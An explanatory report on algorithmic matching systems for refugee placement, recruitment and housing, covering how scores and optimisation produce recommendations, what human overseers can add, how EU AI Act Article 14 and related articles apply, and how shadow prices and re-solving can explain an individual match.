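# Explanation and decision-support interfaces for people who oversee algorithmic matching

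## How matching systems work and what their overseers decide

An algorithmic matching system is software that assigns people to limited places, jobs or other resources. It usually predicts how well each person would do in each place and then searches for the assignment with the best predicted total across the group. In most of the cases that researchers have studied, the software only recommends a match, and an overseer, such as a placement officer or a recruiter, reviews it and can accept or change it. An explanation is information that the overseer gets about why the system recommended that match.

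GeoMatch is a refugee-matching tool from researchers at Stanford, ETH Zurich and other universities. Placement officers at the Swiss State Secretariat for Migration, the federal authority for asylum, took part in a trial of it between January 2020 and June 2023. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how the officers used it. An officer entered a case, meaning a single refugee or a family who would live together, and the screen showed one of Switzerland's 26 cantons. The officer could accept that canton or choose another.

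The officer had little information about each person, because the authority places people from register records without dealing with them in person. The model's inputs were gender, age, marital status, case size, arrival date, nationality and native language. The register doesn't record education, occupation, earlier jobs or command of the local language, which are probably the first things an employment adviser would ask about. Officers did have some information that the model lacked. Many of the reasons they recorded for choosing a different canton concerned family ties, reunification rules or medical needs.

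An officer cannot know how the family would have fared in the other 25 cantons. The trial measured employment over three years, so evidence of a poor placement arrives late and covers only the canton where the family went. The officer also cannot know who will need a place next month, although the recommendation partly depends on it. American officers worked under similar limits. *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) reports that these officers placed refugees before arrival and without an interview, and that the characteristics they had were also in the algorithm's data.

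### Scores first, then the assignment

The 2018 paper by Bansak and colleagues set out the procedure behind GeoMatch, which begins with prediction. The researchers took records of past refugees' backgrounds, times of arrival, assigned locations and later employment, and fitted a separate statistical model for each location. The models use a newcomer's details to produce a score for each location, which predicts how well that person would do there. Separate models are useful because the same trait can help more in one place than in another. French-speaking African refugees in Switzerland, for example, benefited more from the language in French-speaking cantons than in German-speaking ones.

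Most scores estimate an outcome that nobody observes. *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) points out that past records show how a refugee did only in the place where the agency sent them. The models therefore have to estimate how that person would have done elsewhere from comparable people who went there. This works if earlier officers did not choose places for reasons missing from the data. If they sent the most promising people to one city without recording why, the model would attribute those people's better outcomes to the city. An override made for unrecorded reasons slightly distorts later training data in the same way.

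Families move together, so somebody has to decide how the software combines several personal scores into one. Suppose two adults have chances of 0.30 and 0.40 of finding work in a town. The 2018 paper used the probability that at least one of them finds a job, which is 1 − (0.70 × 0.60) = 0.58 if the two chances are independent. The Swiss authority asked for the average, which is 0.35 here. Annie MOORE, a tool that the American resettlement agency HIAS put into use in 2018, adds the scores to get 0.70 expected jobs, so large families count for more in the total. An officer who sees only the final number cannot tell which of these quantities it is.

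The second stage is optimisation, which Ahani, Gölz and colleagues (2021) write as an integer program in *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement*. Let u(i, l) be the score of case i at place l, and let x(i, l) equal 1 if the case goes there and 0 if it does not. The optimiser looks for the x values that maximise the sum of u(i, l) · x(i, l) while sending each case to exactly one place and keeping the number of people sent to each place within its capacity.

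That limit, the capacity constraint, can be severe. Under the Swiss distribution key, Zurich receives about 179 of every 1,000 placements and Appenzell Innerrhoden receives 2. The authority also required a balance of nationalities across cantons. HIAS has to count slots in English classes and available housing as well as people, and rule out towns that lack necessary support, such as support for the family's language or for single parents. Someone working by hand, one case at a time, cannot realistically find the best total, because even twenty people and twenty single places allow about 2.4 billion billion assignments.

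The same two stages serve other purposes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) lists matching refugees to resettlement locations, patients to appointments with clinicians, and blood and organ donors to recipients. Matching candidates to jobs is another large field. The overseer there is usually a recruiter, and many systems stop after the first stage, ranking candidates for a vacancy and leaving the allocation to people. Depending on the setting, success might mean staying in a job or turning up for an appointment, and the designers have to find a proxy for it in the records.

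### Two people and two places

This example shows how the second stage affects an individual recommendation. A and B each need a place, and X and Y each have one slot. The scores are as follows.

| | Place X | Place Y |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Person B | 0.55 | 0.20 |

Only two assignments give both people a place. With A at X and B at Y, the total is 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. With A at Y and B at X, it is 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05, so the optimiser recommends the second.

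The system is working correctly when it recommends the place where A's own score is lower. Both people would do better at X, but B would lose far more by missing it. Moving A to X would raise A's score by 0.10 but lower B's by 0.35, reducing the total by 0.25. An overseer who opens A's file will find the recommendation odd, because A's scores alone don't show the effect on B.

The overseer may still be right to move A. Suppose the officer learns that A's brother runs a restaurant in X and has a job to offer. Swapping A and B raises expected employment if A's true chance of work at X is above 0.85, because that chance plus B's 0.20 at Y must exceed the recommended assignment's total of 1.05. A firm job offer could justify an estimate that high, but a general feeling that A would settle well in X probably could not. The recommendation also depends on B's scores. If B's score at X were 0.25,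 the optimiser would send A to X even if nothing about A had changed.

In practice, B may not have arrived when A is placed. Swiss officers received cases one at a time and had to place each before they knew the next, so GeoMatch simulated the expected caseload and recommended the canton that least disturbed the slots later arrivals were likely to need. An officer can therefore see a recommendation to place A at Y even though X has a free slot and a higher score for A, because a simulated later arrival, B, is likely to need the slot at X.

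The alternative is a greedy rule, which gives each arrival the best place still free. It would put A in X and leave B with Y. On HIAS records from 2014 to 2019, Ahani, Gölz and colleagues found that a greedy rule reached about 90 per cent of the employment achievable with perfect hindsight, while methods that accounted for each remaining slot's shadow price (what one more slot in a full place would add to the total) reached over 98 per cent. Both figures treat the predicted scores as true, so they measure the quality of the allocation, not of the predictions. The researchers worried that staff who saw only a case's own scores would override greedily, using up good places and leaving fewer for later arrivals.

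### Outcomes, preferences and needs

In outcome-based matching, the planner picks a measurable result and maximises its predicted total, without asking people where they would like to live. The potential gains make this appealing to governments. Using American data from 2016, the 2018 paper reported average employment after 90 days of 34 per cent under the actual placements and predicted 48 per cent under optimised ones. Each town would have received the same number of cases as it actually did.

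Preference-based matching starts from rankings that people submit. These can reflect things refugees know that registers don't record, such as which city has a relative's friend with a spare room. In *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching*, Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller (2020) list losing this private information as a limitation of the purely outcome-based approach. They also report that governments are wary of free choice because they fear it would spread refugees very unevenly across regions, and that systematic data on refugees' preferences did not exist at the time.

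They propose a compromise in which the planner sets a minimum average score and the mechanism then takes people in random order. Each person gets their favourite among the places that still have room and would allow everyone else to be placed without the average falling below the minimum. Suppose A comes first and wants X. With A at X the average score is 0.40, against 0.525 for the best assignment. A gets X if the minimum is 0.40 or lower, and Y if it is between 0.40 and 0.525. The researchers also tried the mechanism on data about kindergarten children and schools in Tennessee, using test scores in place of employment.

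Some systems don't use outcome predictions. Farajzadeh, Killea and colleagues built one such system, RUTH, with HIAS to match Ukrainian refugees with American sponsors (*Optimizing Sponsored Humanitarian Parole*, 2023). When a sponsor came forward, the first suitable family in the main queue could accept the offer or turn it down and wait in a separate queue for a location it preferred. By April 2023, 40 families had relocated through RUTH.

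A third option is to match on needs, by comparing what a family requires, such as treatment for a chronic illness, with what a place can provide. More often, needs are constraints on another kind of matching. For example, RUTH and Annie MOORE both exclude pairs where the host could not meet a need.

These differences affect how hard a match is to explain. In a system like RUTH, a complete explanation can be as short as saying that this family was next in line, the sponsor could take them, and they said yes. An outcome-based recommendation is harder to explain because it depends on a forecast for one person, forecasts for everyone else, and the number of free places. Most research on explanation concerns outcome-based systems, where the overseer usually sees very little of what lies behind the recommendation. LMU Munich's *Refugee Integration through Algorithmic Location Matching* lists GeoMatch,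 Annie MOORE, Match'In, Re:Match and RUTH as tools in this field and describes them all as support for human decision-makers.

### What an overseer can add

An override is an overseer's decision to depart from the recommended match. The adherence rate is the share of recommendations that overseers follow. In the Swiss trial it was about 97 per cent.

A rate that high is hard to interpret. Officers may have checked each case and agreed, or they may have relied on the system's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Both would raise the adherence rate. Telling them apart requires including recommendations that are known to be wrong and counting how many the overseers catch.

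A doctor has good reason to be suspicious when a system recommends a treatment that looks worse for the patient than another. Overseers of matching systems cannot rely on this warning sign, because a correct optimiser may produce a recommendation that looks worse for the person in the file. They will do damage if they override every such recommendation, and miss real errors if they learn to approve them all.

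Most of these designs are meant to achieve complementarity, where a human and a system together decide better than either does alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes this from augmentation, where a person does better with the system than without it. An agency could meet that weaker standard and still get worse results than if it had let the software decide.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reviews that work, reports that the losses were in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. The combination beat both when the humans alone were better than the AI, but adding a human usually made results worse when the AI was better.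 The review also reports that the average loss disappeared among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

For matching, this makes it important to say where the human's advantage would come from. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) passes on the advice to name a concrete source, such as different information or a different objective. An officer is unlikely to beat the optimiser at balancing thousands of scores against hundreds of slots, so the officer's advantage, if there is one, lies in knowing facts about particular cases. The recorded Swiss overrides are consistent with this, since many concerned family or medical circumstances rather than second opinions about the labour market. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues concede that if overseers have no such facts, complementarity may not be a goal worth pursuing.

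They also cite growing evidence that people struggle to judge when to override a recommendation. They propose deferral, in which the system makes some of the matches and leaves the rest to the human, so nobody has to review a recommendation. Most deployed tools are instead designed to help the overseer review recommendations well, and explanations are meant to support that review.

### Forms of explanation and what they are for

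Designers have mainly used four forms, often in combination.

- Feature weights show how much each input raised or lowered a score. For A at Y they might show that age counted in A's favour and nationality against.
- A text explanation puts reasons into sentences. It may come from a fixed template or from a language model, and its accuracy depends on how closely the sentences follow the actual calculation.
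- Similar past cases show the overseer people with comparable profiles who went to the same place, along with what became of them.
- A contrastive explanation answers a "why this and not that" question: why Y for A, and not X? It names the alternative and gives the difference that decided the matter.

Feature weights and similar cases were designed to explain single predictions, and they only partly carry over to matching. They can explain A's 0.50 at Y. But an overseer puzzled by A's file wants to know why A was not matched to X, where A had 0.60, and that depends on B and the single slot.

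The best form depends on what the interface is for. One purpose is to help the overseer understand and explain why the system recommended Y, including how other people affected the recommendation. Another is to help the overseer correct the system, which requires noticing when a score rests on a wrong or missing fact and seeing what would be lost by making a change. Ahani, Gölz and colleagues treated support for correction as a basic requirement for Annie MOORE because HIAS staff often know of circumstances outside the model. They aimed to show how an override would affect total employment so that staff could weigh that effect against those circumstances. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, touches on both purposes.

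The remaining purpose is to justify the match to somebody else, such as the family, a host, a court or an auditor. According to Farajzadeh and colleagues, HIAS wanted to be able to tell sponsors why a particular match had happened, and RUTH stores staff's manual choices with timestamps so that auditors can later reconstruct when and why each decision was made. An interface can serve this purpose well and still be poor for correction. "We placed you in Y because people with your background often find work there" may be true and may satisfy the family without helping the officer who reads it judge whether the 0.50 was right.

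## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest duties, including human oversight, apply to high-risk AI systems, a limited class that includes many recruitment tools. Article 14 sets out the oversight duty in five paragraphs. The fifth applies only to remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a result. The first four will apply to high-risk matching systems from December 2027.

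### The text, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires developers to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools" (consolidated text, European Commission's *Article 14* page). The law therefore covers the interface. An agency rule that an officer signs every placement would probably not be enough if the software gave the officer no practical way to check or change a match.

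Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It particularly concerns risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, have been met. This aim differs from complementarity. An officer who moves a dialysis patient to a canton with a suitable hospital reduces a health risk, even if total predicted employment falls. The agency wants officers to raise the employment total by spotting poor scores, but paragraph 2 does not mention this. Studies that measure only whether people improve a system's accuracy therefore test something slightly different from the law's purpose.

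Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. A tool that suggests three towns to an officer would need less oversight than one that places every family automatically unless somebody objects. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. An override function belongs in the software, but the agency has to arrange a second reviewer for medical cases.

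Paragraph 4 lists five abilities. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to exercise them. The right-hand column below applies each ability to a matching tool, using the earlier example in which A goes to Y because B needs the only slot at X.

| Paragraph 4 | Ability | What it could mean on a matching screen |
|---|---|---|
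| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | The officer can look up which facts the model uses and which it lacks, such as education or family ties. A view across many cases shows if one canton suddenly stops receiving single parents. |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | The screen presents the recommendation as an estimate and shows officers how often they accept one without opening the file. |
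| (c) | Correctly interpret the output | The officer can tell whether 0.70 is a chance of work or an expected number of jobs, and can see that A's place depends on B and the single slot at X. |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The officer can place any case by hand, choose another place with room, and undo a placement before the family travels. |
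| (e) | Intervene or stop the system | The officer can suspend recommendations, and the agency can carry on by hand with a correct count of free slots. |

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call this list a loose collection of items at very different levels of abstraction. For example, a stop button is concrete, but a proper understanding of a system's limitations can be interpreted in many ways. They also find it odd that the list singles out automation bias, since tiredness, low motivation and other biases affect overseers too.

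A stop button would be useful in matching if, say, a faulty data import scrambled the nationality codes and made every recommendation that morning wrong. The "safe state" the system must reach is harder to define. Officers who switch from GeoMatch to manual matching mid-month would need to know which free slots it was holding for later arrivals.

Sterz and colleagues also note that point (c) concerns the system's output and that nothing in paragraph 4 mentions its input. This is a serious gap for a placement officer, because a wrong register entry is one of the few errors the officer is well placed to catch. If the register gives the wrong native language for A, all of A's scores may be wrong, and nobody can tell that from the scores.

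### Whether the law requires an explanation

The word "explanation" does not appear in Article 14. Point (c) comes closest, but it mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. The provider's duty is to enable overseers to interpret the output, so the provider is not in breach merely because one officer ignored good information.

On a narrow reading, the provider can choose how to meet point (c). Training and a clear manual could teach officers what the score measures and that other people's needs affect each match. The provider would then not have to explain individual cases on screen. The phrases "for example" and "as appropriate and proportionate" support this reading. So does the reference to "available" tools, which suggests that providers need not invent new ones.

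A functional reading starts from the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. If a person cannot correctly interpret a particular output without information about that case, the provider has to supply that information, whatever the article calls it. This reading is fairly persuasive for matching. An officer may know from general training that capacity constraints affect recommendations and still be unable to tell whether A is going to Y because of B or because somebody left a field blank. However, this duty only requires enough information to interpret the output. A plain display of B's scores and the remaining slots might satisfy it without any text explanation or feature weights.

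The text gives little support to the idea that overseers are entitled to the reasons for every match. The legislators wrote a right to explanation into Article 86 for the people whom decisions affect, and they could have done the same for overseers.

No authority has settled the question. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk and leave compliance with the requirements to later guidelines. They also state that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Even on the functional reading, adding an explanation would not by itself ensure compliance. An explanation that made officers more confident without helping them find mistakes would work against point (b).

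### Providers, deployers and affected people

Article 14 mainly places duties on the provider, and Article 26 covers the deployer's. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, describes the same split, in which providers implement the oversight tools and deployers then choose the people who will carry out the oversight. If a software company supplies a placement tool to a ministry, the company is the provider and the ministry is the deployer. A ministry that has its own tool built and puts it into service under its own name has both roles.

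Good design cannot make up for a deployer's failure here, most clearly in the case of authority. If a placement officer has a working override button but a manager demands a written defence each time the officer uses it, the provider has done its part, but the officer has little authority in practice. Support presumably includes enough time to read the file.

In July 2026 the EU weakened a related duty in Article 4, which had obliged every provider and deployer to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires them only to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 is stricter for high-risk systems and requires the people who oversee them to have the necessary competence. A general introductory course might therefore satisfy Article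 4 but leave a placement officer unqualified to oversee matching.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that describe the oversight measures. This information goes to the organisation, which might not pass it on to its staff. For example, an agency's legal department could have a long and accurate manual while its officers see only the name of a canton.

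Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system in almost any Annex III category, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If the person asks, the deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant might learn that the tool ranked 200 applications, that the recruiter read the top 20, and that theirs ranked lower because of missing experience. The recruiter needed to know more to oversee the ranking, including whether the tool had missed experience that the CV described in unusual words.

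Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is older and applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. Having a human in the process can keep a decision outside this rule, which gives organisations a reason to add one even if that person does very little. Relying on this became riskier in 2023, when the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it. That reasoning might also apply to a placement agency whose officers accept nearly every recommendation without reading it.

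### Which matching systems are high-risk

A matching system usually becomes high-risk through Article 6(2), which refers to the uses listed in Annex III. These fall into eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and migration. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list of uses as exhaustive, so a matching system is not high-risk just because it has serious consequences for people. The Commission can change the list only through a formal procedure.

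Under the draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and the Act already requires human oversight of systems on the list. Providers also cannot avoid the list by dividing a system into parts. If one module predicts employment and another assigns places, and together they influence decisions about individuals, the European Commission would assess them as one system.

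Article 6(3) exempts systems on the list that perform a narrow procedural task, improve a human activity that is already complete, detect patterns in past decisions without influencing them, or do preparatory work. The Commission's examples include scheduling job interviews, tidying the language of a finished decision, checking past hiring for bias and translating an asylum interview. None of these exceptions applies to a system that profiles people, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS also stresses in its guidance, *High risk AI systems*.

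Profiling, a term the Act takes from the GDPR, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for instance to predict their performance at work. Estimating that a named refugee has a 0.50 chance of employment in a certain town is a clear case. An outcome-based matching system that falls under one of the listed uses can therefore almost never qualify for the exceptions.

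#### Recruitment

Recruitment is the easiest case, because point 4(a) of Annex III names systems for recruiting or selecting people. One of the European Commission's published draft examples for employment is a tool that scores CVs against job descriptions and gives recruiters a ranking, such as a top five. Recruiters can review and override the ranking, but the tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. Another example is a system that employment agencies use to rank candidates for vacancies or suggest vacancies to jobseekers. Caseworkers may rely heavily on its results to get through large numbers of applications.

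Whether a matching tool is high-risk depends on who uses it as well as what it calculates. A tool that ranks vacancies for a candidate is not on the high-risk list if the candidate controls it and is the only person who sees the results. A similar tool is high-risk if an employment agency uses it to decide which vacancies to show the candidate.

Point 4(b) covers systems that affect working relationships. One of the draft examples is a system that assigns teachers or doctors to public posts after a competitive exam, using exam scores, geographical preferences, seniority and vacancies. Candidates can appeal, but in practice the administration relies on the list the system produces.

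#### Schools and apprenticeships

Point 3(a) uses the word "assign", so school assignment is on the list too. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page describes a municipal system that allocates children to schools by home address, catchment area, capacity and whether a sibling already attends. It also describes a regional employment agency that matches people to apprenticeships using aptitude tests and earlier education. The Commission regards both as profiling, which rules out the exceptions. That is a broad view in the school case, because the system sorts children by criteria such as address and siblings without predicting how any of them will do.

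Some providers of school assignment software could first argue that it isn't an AI system. Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, which might cover software that applies a fixed priority order and breaks ties by lottery. The argument is weaker for software that searches for the best overall assignment. Regulation 2026/1744 added an annex with codes for the types of AI system that outside assessors may check, and one code includes systems based on "search and optimisation".

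#### Housing

Housing assistance falls under point 5(a), which covers public authorities' decisions about essential assistance. *Recital 58*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains this entry and lists it among the benefits covered. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives a high-risk example of matching, a system that ranks applicants for particular social housing units by income, household size, age and other details. A private landlord's tool for choosing tenants would not fall under point 5(a) unless the landlord acted on behalf of a public authority.

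#### Refugee placement

It is uncertain whether refugee placement systems count as high-risk. Point 7 of Annex III covers migration and asylum, but it names only four uses: polygraphs and similar tools, assessing risks that a person poses, helping to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and detecting or identifying people. None of the examples on the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page involves choosing where a refugee will live. Placement in a region normally happens after the authority has allowed someone to stay, or alongside the asylum procedure without deciding its outcome. The recruitment point doesn't fit either, because a system that predicts employment in a canton doesn't select anyone for a job.

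The best argument for including placement systems relies on point 5(a). The Commission's examples under this point include a tool that distributes scarce home-care hours among people who are already eligible, because the tool materially influences their access to care. A placement system that decides which refugee families get housing with support for a disabled child might also materially influence access to support. However, point 5(a) is about evaluating eligibility and granting or withdrawing benefits, and a regional placement system usually gives everyone a place. The Commission also excludes from this point a system that uses anonymised data to match people with support services that suit their needs.

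On the present list, a tool that only distributes refugees by predicted employment probably isn't high-risk, while one that also rations housing or care might be. This is odd, because the Commission's stated concern about migration systems is that the people affected are often vulnerable and depend on what authorities decide, and that is equally true of a family waiting to learn where it will live. For agencies inside the EU, including the one that places refugees in the Netherlands, Article 14 may therefore be a useful standard for interface design but not a legal duty. The GDPR applies to them in any case.

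The Act applies to providers that place systems on the market or put them into service in the Union, wherever the providers are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It does not govern Swiss or American agencies as such, so Swiss placements with GeoMatch are outside its scope. If GeoMatch's developers supplied the tool to an EU member state, they could become providers under the Act, but Article 14 would bind them only if the tool counted as high-risk there.

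### Dates, guidelines and standards

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, which the EU published in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. High-risk systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

If a provider puts a system on the market before the new date, the high-risk duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. According to the regulation's recitals, this covers every unit of the same type and model, so a vendor could go on selling an unchanged recruitment tool after December 2027 without meeting Article 14. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. It is not obvious how the rule on design changes applies to a matching model that its provider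 retrains each year on new outcomes, because retraining can change many recommendations without changing the design.

The recitals cite late standards as one of the main reasons for the postponement. European standardisation bodies are supposed to write harmonised standards that turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply. A standard on human oversight could settle practical matters such as what an override function has to record. Sterz and colleagues warn that the presumption has limits, because a court can still ask whether the oversight was effective in the sense of paragraph 1.

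The Commission was also late with its guidelines on classification, which were due on 2 February 2026, according to the IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a report from an association of privacy professionals. A draft appeared in May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a post by a compliance software company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. These guidelines would help an agency find out whether its system is high-risk, but not what a sufficient oversight screen looks like. Designers of oversight interfaces will have more need of the separate guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26, which the Act requires the Commission to issue.

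### What an interface can contribute

Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't define "effective". Sterz and colleagues propose a definition. They start from the aim in paragraph 2 and ask what a person needs to reduce a risk. Under their definition, an overseer is effective only if four conditions all hold to a sufficient degree.

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
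- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would help.
- Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through. An exhausted or badly distracted person may lack it.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly, which here means wanting to reduce risks while giving due weight to other interests.

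According to the paper, the first three together make a person morally responsible for what happens. This helps to explain why weak oversight is unfair to the overseer as well as to the people affected. An agency that puts an officer's name on the form without giving them usable information is arranging for that officer to take the blame for decisions they could not properly assess.

Overseers need real causal power. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. In a placement agency, the equivalent might be an override that a central office routinely reverses, or one that officers can use only when another place is available, if none ever is. How much power overseers need depends on the setting. For a tool that recommends university applicants, Sterz and colleagues suggest that it might be enough to be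 able to disregard the output and report problems to the provider.

They then mark which conditions each of 16 factors that help or hinder oversight usually affects. Five of the factors are features of the technical design. Options to intervene give the overseer causal power. Adaptable systems can add to causal power and epistemic access. Understandable systems, readable inputs and outputs, and a preselection of cases for review improve epistemic access. None of the five is marked as improving self-control or fitting intentions, which depend on the person and the workplace.

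An explanation can therefore contribute to one of the four conditions, epistemic access. It may tell an officer why A is going to Y, but the officer may still be too tired to think about it or see no point in trying. Most of Article 14(4) also concerns knowledge and power. Sterz and colleagues connect points (a) and (c) with epistemic access, (d) and (e) with causal power and self-control, and (b) with epistemic access and self-control. They find little in the Act about fitting intentions beyond automation bias, which can erode them, and fines, which give organisations a reason to take oversight seriously.

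Their division doesn't quite fit interfaces. They list independent thinking under the work environment and mention showing the system's output only after the overseer has reached a view, though they note that people are less accepting of systems that make them think first. The interface controls when the output appears. A placement screen could ask the officer to note any medical or family constraints before it shows the recommended canton, which might stop the recommendation from influencing how the officer reads the file.

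Officers who expect to justify their decisions may pay closer attention. But if a matching interface requires a reason for every override and none for acceptances, they may accept recommendations they believe are wrong, because agreeing is less work and easier to defend. Asking for a short reason in a random sample of accepted cases would reduce this problem.

A recruiter who oversees a ranking for fairness often also has to find the strongest candidates quickly. These two jobs conflict if correcting an unfair ranking means interviewing people who look weaker on paper. Sterz and colleagues use a hiring manager as their example of this conflict. Software cannot remove it, and the remedy would be to give the fairness review to somebody else.

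### Testing compliance by checklist or by experiment

Even with a good definition of effective oversight, auditors need a way to recognise it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of methods, from checklists to experiments.

An auditor can use a checklist based on the clauses of Article 14. For a recruitment tool, the auditor might check whether recruiters know that they tend to over-trust rankings, whether they have been taught the tool's limitations, and whether they can stop it. The company could add items on whether it has named the overseers and given them authority, as Article 26 requires, and whether it can answer a rejected applicant under Article 86. A checklist costs little and resembles the audits that companies already know. But a company can tick every item while its recruiters interview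 the top five names each time without looking further.

Langer and colleagues see no natural end to such a list, because auditors could always add requirements about skills, working hours or job design. They also worry that, until there are concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify whatever it had built as the best option available.

Experiments test directly whether oversight works. Overseers use the system for a set period while testers record whether the overseers notice problematic outputs, intervene when necessary and correctly override bad recommendations. Testers can also compare interfaces, for example ones with different explanations, to see which best supports oversight. Langer and colleagues accept that these experiments are expensive and need people who know how to run behavioural studies. The results also may not carry over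 to other settings, and nobody has decided whether a provider would have to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff.

Matching makes such a test harder to design, because nobody observes the outcomes of the placements not chosen. Testers could plant errors that can be confirmed without a forecast, such as a false native language or a town that lacks the treatment a child needs. They would also have to include correct recommendations that look wrong, like A's placement at Y. If a test has 200 recommendations and 20 planted errors, an officer who rejects everything catches all 20 but also rejects the other 180, so mistaken overrides matter as much as errors caught.

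Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, using an experiment where a checklist gives no clear result. For matching, the two methods could also be divided between provider and deployer. The provider could test its interface in an experiment with real placement officers or recruiters before selling it, and each deployer could use a checklist for local conditions such as training, time per case and authority to override. A small employer could not afford its own behavioural study, but it can check how much time its recruiter has for each application.

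## What an explanation of a match has to contain

A match depends on the person's scores and on the competition for slots, but feature weights describe only the scores. A screen that attributed A's match at Y to A's age and native language would mislead the officer, because the same inputs give A a higher score at X. To understand the recommendation, the officer needs to know how much the slot at X is worth to someone else.

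### What a slot is worth

A linear programme puts this competition into numbers. For A and B, it chooses four quantities, none below zero, to maximise

0.60·x(A, X) + 0.50·x(A, Y) + 0.55·x(B, X) + 0.20·x(B, Y)

under these constraints:

- x(A, X) + x(A, Y) = 1 and x(B, X) + x(B, Y) = 1, so that each person gets one place.
- x(A, X) + x(B, X) ≤ 1 and x(A, Y) + x(B, Y) ≤ 1, so that neither place takes more than one person.

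The programme allows fractions, such as half of A going to X, but when every case is a single person, there is always a best solution in whole numbers. In this example, that solution places A at Y and B at X, with a total of 1.05.

Solving the programme also gives a shadow price for each capacity constraint. To see how the prices work, imagine that people pay for a slot out of their score and choose the place that leaves them with the most. The right prices, p(X) and p(Y), lead both people to choose their recommended places:

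- A chooses Y if 0.50 − p(Y) ≥ 0.60 − p(X), so X must cost at least 0.10 more than Y.
- B chooses X if 0.55 − p(X) ≥ 0.20 − p(Y), so X can cost at most 0.35 more than Y.

Both people need a place, so only the difference between the prices matters, and we can set Y's price at zero. X's price then lies between 0.10 and 0.35. A would gain 0.10 by moving to X, but X's price is at least that much, so the move cannot raise the total.

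The low end of the range, 0.10, is the gain from adding a second slot at X, which would let A join B there and raise the total to 1.15. The high end, 0.35, is the loss if X lost its only slot and Y had room for both people, which would lower the total to 0.70. An officer who moves A to X takes the slot away from B, so the higher price is the relevant one. Subtracting A's gain of 0.10 from 0.35 gives the loss of 0.25. If the screen showed a price from the middle of the range, say 0.20, the officer would think the move would lower the total by only 0.10.

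Ahani and colleagues built prices like these into Annie MOORE. Their method recommends the place with the highest score after subtracting the price of every slot the family would use. An officer could read the price list quickly and use it for every case that day. The prices are less exact for families, because taking five slots at once can lower the total score of other cases by more than five times the price of one slot. The researchers found that this made almost no difference to total employment in their tests, but it could matter for an individual override in a small town with six slots left.

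### Solving again with the officer's alternative

A price list doesn't show who would have to move. The system can work that out by solving the problem again with the officer's choice fixed:

1. The officer names an alternative, here X for A.
2. The system adds the constraint x(A, X) = 1 and looks for the best assignment of everyone else.
3. If no assignment is possible, it names the rule that prevents one, such as a nationality quota.
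4. Otherwise, it compares the new assignment with the original and shows who moves and how the total changes.

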